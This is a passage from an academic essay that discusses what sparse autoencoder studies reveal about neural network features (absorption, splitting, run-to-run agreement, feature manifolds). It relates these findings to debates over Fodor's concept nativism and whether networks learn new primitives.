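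Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only together with another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Ordinary splitting is easier to recognize. For example, one dictionary had separate entries for lowercase and uppercase L, which together covered the words starting with that letter. Absorption leaves exceptions that researchers will miss if they look only at the inputs that activate an entry most.

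### Missing entries and entries with parts

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features have no smaller parts). To test for completeness, they inserted single entries from a larger dictionary for the language model GPT-2 Small into a smaller one. If the error fell, the entry added information the smaller one lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then counted twice.

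In a dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half that size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", on which the smaller dictionary made unusually large errors. Some of the additional entries in a larger dictionary therefore capture information that the smaller one lacked, rather than splitting its existing entries.

One test of whether dictionary entries are atomic used a second autoencoder, trained on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. This autoencoder had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. For example, it rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the entries of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. A language model given descriptions of an entry's parts picked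 the right entry from five options 73% of the time.

Leask and colleagues conclude that entries in large dictionaries are often not atomic, but the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The test also compares directions, which can overlap without one feature being composed of the other, as with "Christmas" and "December" in the network that compressed Wikipedia passages. The Einstein direction could overlap with the science direction because texts about Einstein are usually about science. To show that the Einstein feature is complex in Fodor's sense, researchers would have to show that GPT-2 computes it from features for science and Germany rather than directly from the name.

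### How far dictionaries agree

If a network has one set of features, autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7:

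| Model | Dictionary size | Entries shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 131,072 | 30% |

Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in no other dictionary. Many of these entries were easy to interpret, so a single run misses features people would recognize as meaningful.

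Agreement also depends on the method. Both results come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest entries active. Autoencoders that penalize the total strength of their entries agreed more. Earlier work with smaller dictionaries of that kind found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the autoencoder's loss function, which has many local minima, so two runs can reach different solutions even if the network has a single best decomposition. Bricken and colleagues had compared dictionaries for two separately trained copies of their model. The typical entry had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Dictionaries therefore capture something that recurs across networks, though no single dictionary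 captures all of it.

### Features that form curves and surfaces

A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, but some features seem to need more than one. In GPT-2, the activations for the days of the week form a circle, as numbers do in networks trained on modular addition. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points spread around a circle. As the number of entries grew, each entry covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of entries. A researcher could easily mistake these arcs for separate features.

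A common manifold could also take up dictionary entries that would otherwise go to rarer features. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n entries is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, adding entries to common manifolds eventually reduces the loss more than finding rare features. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only three million features.

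It is not known whether this happens in real networks. When the toy data varied in distance from the center as well as in angle, the autoencoders stopped dividing up the manifold and the loss leveled off early.

Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that every autoencoder design favors some geometries over others. An entry in a standard autoencoder is active when w·x + b is positive, where w and b are its encoder weights and bias. Its active region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary, so no single entry can pick out a cluster of activations surrounded by others. A TopK autoencoder is built on the assumption that every input contains the same number of features. If a dictionary divides a circle representing the days of the week into seven separate entries, the division may result more from the autoencoder's design than from the network's representation.

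### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that general features would survive. They named the method after Russian nesting dolls. It trains dictionaries of increasing size together, each containing all the smaller ones. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which applies it to a medical model, writes the main part of the loss as

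L = Σ_m ‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m)‖²

where m runs over the chosen sizes, such as 100 and 1,000. If "starts with S" is entry 20 and "short" is entry 700, the first 100 entries have to represent the first letter of "short" without help from entry 700. Leaving a gap in the general entry now increases the error.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these dictionaries are among the best at tasks such as removing a chosen concept from a model. But different runs may still find different features. Researchers also choose the nested sizes, so the levels in the dictionary need not correspond to levels in the network.

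### If the tools are imperfect

A network may have a definite set of primitives that current dictionaries recover badly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable. They prove that no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly while always using fewer than K entries. A dictionary with fewer entries overall would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once.

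The theorem requires all combinations of K features to occur, with strengths that vary independently. The colored shapes do not meet this condition, because no shape is both red and blue, and every feature has the same strength. Text does not fully meet it either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

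A related theorem about general and specific features implies that a general feature lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Suppose a network has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has only two entries, the best choice is one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", so no entry covers all pets. With three entries, each feature can have its own.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. They looked at the entry for words starting with "a" and measured how many words with each two-letter beginning activated it:

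| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Allowing more active entries in the smaller dictionaries removed the dip, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused the splitting. In dictionaries of 4,096 entries for two embedding models, about 70% of the directions had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

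This is good evidence that splitting can stop, but weaker evidence that a complete set of atoms exists. Entries could also persist because the texts contain strong regularities that any dictionary would capture. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active entries lowered the agreement between runs.

Suppose a language model has a base64 feature at step 5,000, and an entry for base64 digits first appears in its dictionary at step 20,000. If this conclusion is right, the splitting happens in the dictionary and not in the network, so the digit feature either formed around step 20,000 or existed earlier and went undetected. A better tool could show which. Crosscoders have the same problem, since they can also spread one feature over several entries. Peng and colleagues treat general and specific features as separate atoms, so on their view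 the digit feature could be a new primitive even though the base64 feature came first.

### If a network has primitives at several grains

A different conclusion is that both the broad and the fine features are real. The predictions that Bricken and colleagues studied support this. In mathematical writing, "the" has some effects on the model's predictions that are common to every branch of mathematics and others that are specific to machine learning. A full description therefore needs broad features for the shared effects and fine features for the specific ones.

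On this view, "primitive" has a clear meaning only at a given level of detail, because features at different levels can be defined in terms of each other. The base64 feature can be defined as "base64 letter or base64 digit or base64 symbol", which makes the broad feature complex. But the base64 digit feature can also be defined as "base64 and digit", which makes the finer feature the complex one. Both definitions fit the same pattern of activity, so we can't tell which feature is primitive from a list of the inputs that activate each one.

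How the network computes the features might settle which one is primitive. If the feature for digits in base64 gets its input from the general base64 feature and a digit feature, it is complex, and training composed it from existing parts. If it gets its input directly from the text and the general base64 feature adds up the finer ones, the general feature is complex. The network may also compute both separately from the same input, so that neither is built from the other.

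In the example, then, the digit feature is new only at the fine grain. It split from the old feature if training reused that feature's weights and inputs, which researchers can examine with interventions at successive checkpoints. Anyone claiming that a network has gained a primitive would have to specify the grain, since two researchers who choose different grains could disagree and both be right.

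### If there is no fact about a network's primitives

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the most sustained criticism of the "strong feature hypothesis", Smith's term for the idea that everything a network does is made up of directions that each have a single clear meaning. Smith considers a weaker version of the hypothesis, that networks represent many properties as directions, well supported.

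Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts in only one way. The concept "dog" seems simple, but it could also be a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have separate features for "dog" and "greyhound". Listing more concepts does not help. Smith compares it to what a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story does when he gives every number its own name and so misses the point of a number system.

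Some internal variables may also have no meaning that researchers could find by examining inputs. A computer program that repeats an operation ten times keeps a counter, which affects what the program does but corresponds to nothing in its input. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can also contain knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose one move because it searched 200 moves ahead, without any part of it representing that reason. Smith suggests that circuits may be more basic than features, and that features may sometimes be only a by-product of the computation.

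Smith concludes only that the strong hypothesis is probably false. Showing that there is no fact about which features are a network's primitives would require something like Quine's argument about translation. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, and argued that the evidence cannot determine whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Similarly, two dictionaries might reproduce a network's activations and predict the results of every intervention equally well, but divide the activations into different features. There would then be no reason to call either set of features the network's primitives.

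Nobody has shown that two different sets of features can both reproduce a real network's activations accurately and predict the effects of interventions equally well. The disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found falls well short of showing this, because their dictionaries reproduce the activations imperfectly and may differ in how well they predict interventions. In small networks, interventions can give strong evidence for one description over another. For example, if a network uses a circle to do modular addition, someone could divide the circle into arcs and call each arc a feature, but they would then have to explain why adding a number moves every arc by the same angle.

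If there is no fact about which features are primitive, the digit feature in the example is new or split from the old one only relative to a dictionary. Researchers could still find out when the model's predictions began to depend on the difference between digits and letters in base64. They can change the input and measure the output at each checkpoint, without deciding which features are primitive.

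## Learned, triggered or merely caused: how nativists and their critics read this evidence

Even if researchers agreed on what a network's primitives are and found that training had added one, Fodor could still deny that the network learned it. He could say that the data triggered it, or that training caused it in some way that does not count as learning, just as a blow to the head might leave someone with a new concept.

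Checking whether a feature's content changes to fit the data, as proposed at the start, can help separate these possibilities. Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, quotes Fodor's 1975 remark that triggering stimuli "may have an arbitrary relation to the structures they release". If a feature is triggered, then, we have no reason to expect its content to change to fit the data.

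### The nativist's best case

The designer fixes the range of possible weight settings before training, but Fodor himself denied that this makes every possible outcome a hypothesis the learner already has.

The influence of the random initial weights is better evidence for nativism. These weights helped determine which frequencies survived in modular addition and which subnetworks of LeNet became winning tickets. A nativist can say that experience works on existing structure, and that this structure partly determines the result.

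In 2008, Fodor turned this into a theory of how people acquire concepts. He wanted to avoid the view that concepts simply grow, as fingers do, so he proposed that people first learn a stereotype from experience. If the stereotype is close enough to an attractor, a stable state that a system moves into from nearby states, the brain settles there automatically and the person has the concept. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Fodor thought that the initial arrangement of attractors must be innate, though maturation and learning might modify it later.

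A simple equation shows how this works:

dx/dt = x(c² − x²)

Any positive starting value of x ends up at c, and any negative one at −c. If c is 1, then 0.2 and 1.7 both lead to 1. If biology has fixed c, experience can only determine whether x ends up at c or −c.

Training looks similar in some ways, since gradient descent also moves a network from its starting point toward a stable state, and small initial differences can decide which one. This version of nativism requires only a landscape with the right stable states, not a brain or network that stores half a million finished concepts.

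### Where the landscape comes from

In a neural network, the training data help to shape the landscape. Gradient descent reduces errors on those data, so different data generally produce different stable states. The linear network that learned about canaries and salmon is the clearest case. The strength of each pattern in the network grew until it matched the pattern's strength in the data. If the initial strength is small and positive, its exact value affects how long this takes but not the result.

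In the modular arithmetic networks, which are nonlinear, the order of the numbers around the circles also depended on the arithmetic table. A landscape fixed before training would need a valley for every possible order.

Margolis and Laurence raise a related problem for Fodor's account of people. The best examples of basic colors are much the same across cultures, but the boundaries between colors differ, and children acquire the boundaries of their own community. If similar stereotypes led to the same attractors, children everywhere should draw the same boundaries. Fodor could answer that learning reshapes the landscape, but then the innate landscape would explain less of the result.

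They also think the first step in Fodor's account conflicts with his argument against learning. If all learning is hypothesis testing, and a hypothesis must already contain what the learner is trying to acquire, nobody can learn a stereotype either. If people learn stereotypes some other way, they might learn concepts that way too.

The influence of the random start does not by itself make any feature innate. Japola-DesVergnes points out that an innate mechanism for forming concepts is different from an innate concept, and that Fodor came close to conceding this in 1998, when he wrote that acquiring RED requires only innate sensory equipment, which has no content of its own. Similarly, a network can start with an architecture, a learning rule and a random preference for some frequencies, but no feature that represents anything.

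### From information to representation

Most replies to Fodor explain how a learner acquires a new representation by using ones it already has. The philosopher Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that a new representation can also develop from parts that represent nothing.

The argument answers a dilemma that Fodor posed for connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. Connectionists often say that mental representations are distributed, meaning spread over many units, and Fodor asked what they are distributed over. If the answer is neurons, the claim is only about how the brain implements thought. If the answer is other representations, such as units for fur and tails that together represent a dog, connectionism is just the old program of building concepts out of simpler ones, which Fodor thought had failed.

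Shea answers that they can be distributed over units that carry information without representing anything. One event carries correlational information about another if it changes the other's probability. Suppose 40% of the sounds in a text are vowels, but the figure rises to 43% when a certain untrained unit is active. The unit then carries a little information about vowels. It also carries information about many other things, and the network does not use it to keep track of any of them. Philosophers agree that representation requires more than correlation, though they disagree about what else it requires.

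Even input units may represent nothing individually. Shea describes a network for classifying colors that received 12 light measurements, each written as eight binary digits, for 96 inputs in all. The number 211, for example, becomes 11010011, and each digit only makes sense as part of the whole number.

Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987 to convert written English into a code for its pronunciation. Its weights started at random values, and its hidden-layer activations at first formed no relevant groups. Training corrected the network's outputs but set no targets for the hidden layer. After training, the hidden-layer activations fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants.

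Shea applies two theories of content to decide whether these groups are representations. The first is Fodor's own asymmetric dependence theory. Roughly, a symbol means COW if cows cause it and anything else that causes it, such as a horse on a dark night, does so only because cows do. NETtalk's vowel group also responds to certain letter shapes, but plausibly only because tracking vowels helps the network produce the right sounds, so its content is "vowel". Before training, none of the correlations had this kind of priority over the others.

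According to the second theory, Shea's infotel semantics, a representation's content is whichever correlation explains why training or evolution made the system behave as it does. On this theory too, the hidden layer contains representations only after training.

NETtalk's input units represented strings of text throughout. Shea argues that they only helped to cause the new representation and did not supply its content, because nothing in the network defines a vowel as a complicated property of letter strings. Fodor's dilemma assumes that the same things both represent and explain how representations develop. In NETtalk, patterns of activity represent, while individual units explain how those patterns developed.

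The example has two weaknesses. The modelers supplied the correct sounds, so a nativist could treat "vowel" as a list of those sounds. The two groups also show only that the distinction is present in the hidden layer, and although Shea says that later processing uses it, he does not describe a test that removes it. The circles in modular addition are better evidence of use, because deleting their frequencies damaged the network's answers.

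Laurence and Margolis doubt that connectionism has any special advantage against Fodor. In their view, some networks merely combine smaller features, so his objections to definitions and prototypes apply to them too, while others fit solutions that do not depend on connectionism.

### How existing representations can support a new primitive

Laurence and Margolis's own solution relies on sustaining mechanisms, an idea Margolis developed in the 1990s. Under a causal theory of content such as Fodor's, a concept means "dog" because it stands in the right causal relation to dogs. A sustaining mechanism is whatever maintains that relation.

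In the case of DOG, a child could see a dog, form a new mental symbol and begin to associate information with it, starting with shape, which matters a great deal to young children. In experiments by Barbara Landau and colleagues, three-year-olds who had learned a new word for an object applied it to other objects of the same shape 95% of the time and to objects of a different shape 60% of the time. The child also assumes that dogs share some hidden nature, and so will stop calling a lifelike toy a dog. Together, the stored information and this assumption make the symbol track dogs.

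The information does not define DOG, because someone else could have the same concept with quite different beliefs about dogs. Similarly, the ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing they were holes in the sky. DOG is therefore primitive, even though the child needed other representations to acquire it.

If a network computes a feature from others, that is evidence that the feature is complex, but not proof. In an image classifier, the window and wheel detectors might be a sustaining mechanism for a primitive car feature rather than parts of its content. But the comparison with the child is incomplete, because a child who discovers that the dog is a toy can take back the mistake. Errors change the classifier's weights during training, but once the weights are fixed, nothing corrects a car detector that responds to a bus. This makes it harder to say that the detector means "car"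 rather than "windows above wheels".

Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, accepts that people could learn a primitive concept in this way but doubts that children usually do. A liquid is water because of its chemistry, but Cain argues that whether it is milk depends on its source and purpose, so a chemically identical liquid made in a laboratory by intelligent reptiles would not be milk. Children hear about the sources and uses of both liquids but rarely learn which facts make something water or milk. A general belief in hidden natures therefore does not determine which concept they acquire.

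The same problem can arise in a network. If every dog in the training photographs has fur, the photographs may not determine whether a feature represents dogs or furry animals of a certain shape. Researchers can at least test the network on hairless dogs, but they may find that the feature has no precise content.

### What Rule and Piantadosi dispute

Rule and Piantadosi accept much of Fodor's reasoning about hypothesis testing but reject three related assumptions. One is that acquiring a concept should increase a mind's expressive power. They argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning they could carry out any possible computation given unlimited time and memory. Such a mind has no expressive power left to gain, so the fact that concept learning adds none is not an objection to it.

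Real minds have limits, and learning can extend what they can express within them. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time. It cannot directly express a concept that needs six primitives, but it can build two chunks of three primitives, name each chunk, and then combine the two names. Similarly, a product that a staircase network has already learned can help it find a longer one. Both examples involve complex representations, so they do not show that a learner can gain a new primitive.

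Rule and Piantadosi also challenge the idea that a concept has no structure if it contains no other concepts. A character in a text file is made of bits, not other characters. DOG could similarly be made of simpler computations that are not concepts. If those computations represent nothing, DOG still counts as primitive in the sense used here. This much is compatible with Shea's view. But Rule and Piantadosi think a mind could learn by testing hypotheses built from such parts, whereas Shea denies that learning has to involve hypotheses.

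Their third target is the assumption that a mind either has a concept or lacks it. They propose a measure:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is how much of that information the learner must get from the environment. Two word processors illustrate the difference. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits, and an ordinary word processor must get nearly all of them from the typist. A program with one unlabeled button per chapter needs only about 57 bits, enough to put the 19 chapters in order, because it already contains almost the whole book.

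The measure can also be applied, roughly, to the network that learned multiplication modulo 113. Picking out one circular order of 112 symbols takes about 598 bits. The multiplication table supplies about 593 of these by ruling out all but 24 orders. Choosing among the 24 takes fewer than 5 bits, and the random start can contribute to that choice. By this estimate, the network had less than 1% of the information about the order before training. The estimate ignores the information needed to specify that the numbers should form a circle at all.

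Measuring where information comes from does not establish that a concept was learned, because a surgeon who implanted the concept would also supply information from outside. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that a learner might extract information by a process more like triggering. They answer that Bayesian inference, a standard model of rational learning, also changes how much information a learner needs to select a concept. This helps their case for people, but the argument may not extend to neural networks, because gradient descent is not generally Bayesian inference.

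### What follows the data and what does not

The test of dependence on data gives different results for different properties of a network:

| Property | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order of numbers around a circle | The arithmetic table | The order changed to fit the new table |
| Frequencies of the circles | The random seed | The frequencies changed, with the same table |
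| Induction heads | The amount of repetitive text | Their timing or strength changed, but not their function |

The order passes the test, and the frequencies do not.

It is unclear whether induction heads are learned or triggered, because the experiments varied how much of the text was repetitive but not what the repetition predicted. A better test would train models on text in which a token's second appearance is followed by the token that preceded its first. If the heads came to copy that preceding token, the data would have determined their function. If they still formed and copied the token that followed the first appearance, triggering would be the better explanation.

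The same test applies to the critics' own models. Margolis and Laurence say the mechanism that produces ZEBRA after encounters with zebras would have produced other concepts after encounters with lions or giraffes. Shea gives the example of a baby learning to recognize a man called John. Newborns prefer to look at moving, face-like patterns, and this unlearned preference gives a second system the input it needs to tell individual faces apart. If the baby had spent time with someone else, it would have learned that person's face instead.

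If John merely triggered the concept JOHN, it would be an accident that meeting John was necessary. Fodor addressed this problem for doorknobs in 1998 by suggesting that being a doorknob partly consists in how human minds respond to typical doorknobs, so it is no surprise that doorknobs produce the concept DOORKNOB. Shea replies that being John does not consist in how anyone responds to him.

One way to test Shea's account would be to retrain NETtalk on an invented pronunciation code that pairs letters and sounds differently. If the groups in the hidden layer changed to match the new code, that would support the account. Shea discusses only the version trained on English.

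Passing the test rules out triggering, at least as Fodor described it, but does not prove that learning took place. Laurence and Margolis mention the philosopher Jerry Samet's comparison of acquiring concepts to taking photographs. A photograph depends on the scene and matches it, but a camera does not learn. Training differs from photography because a change in the weights normally persists only if it helps reduce the error or at least does not increase it.

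### Whether learning has to be rational

Margolis and Laurence list three typical signs of learning, though they don't define it. Interaction with the environment changes the mind, the system that changes has the function of responding in that way, and what it acquires is related in content to the experience. Training on data arguably has all three, if a network's functions can come from its designers.

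Fodor also requires the learner to use the experience as evidence for or against a hypothesis, and Shea's account cannot meet this requirement. If the hidden units represent nothing before training, they cannot express a hypothesis or count as reasons for one. If they already represent enough to express the right hypothesis, then by Fodor's argument the new feature adds nothing the network could not already represent. The lack of prior representation that makes a feature a new primitive for Shea therefore prevents its acquisition from being rational in Fodor's sense.

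Fodor could therefore accept everything Shea says about NETtalk and conclude, in line with his 2008 theory, that the vowel representation is neither learned nor innate. But he would then have to group training with surgery and blows to the head, even when the data can be used to explain why the network acquired one feature and not another.

Margolis and Laurence propose a weaker standard of rationality. The learner does not have to recognize its experience as evidence, as long as the process reliably produces concepts that fit the environment. Training can meet that standard even if the hidden layer contains no hypothesis.

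Content still explains part of what happened in NETtalk. The network changed because its output stood for the wrong sound. But the correction contained no instruction to separate vowels from consonants, and Shea explains that separation by correlations among units. He thinks Fodor was right that many representations develop in ways their content cannot explain, but wrong to infer that they must be innate.
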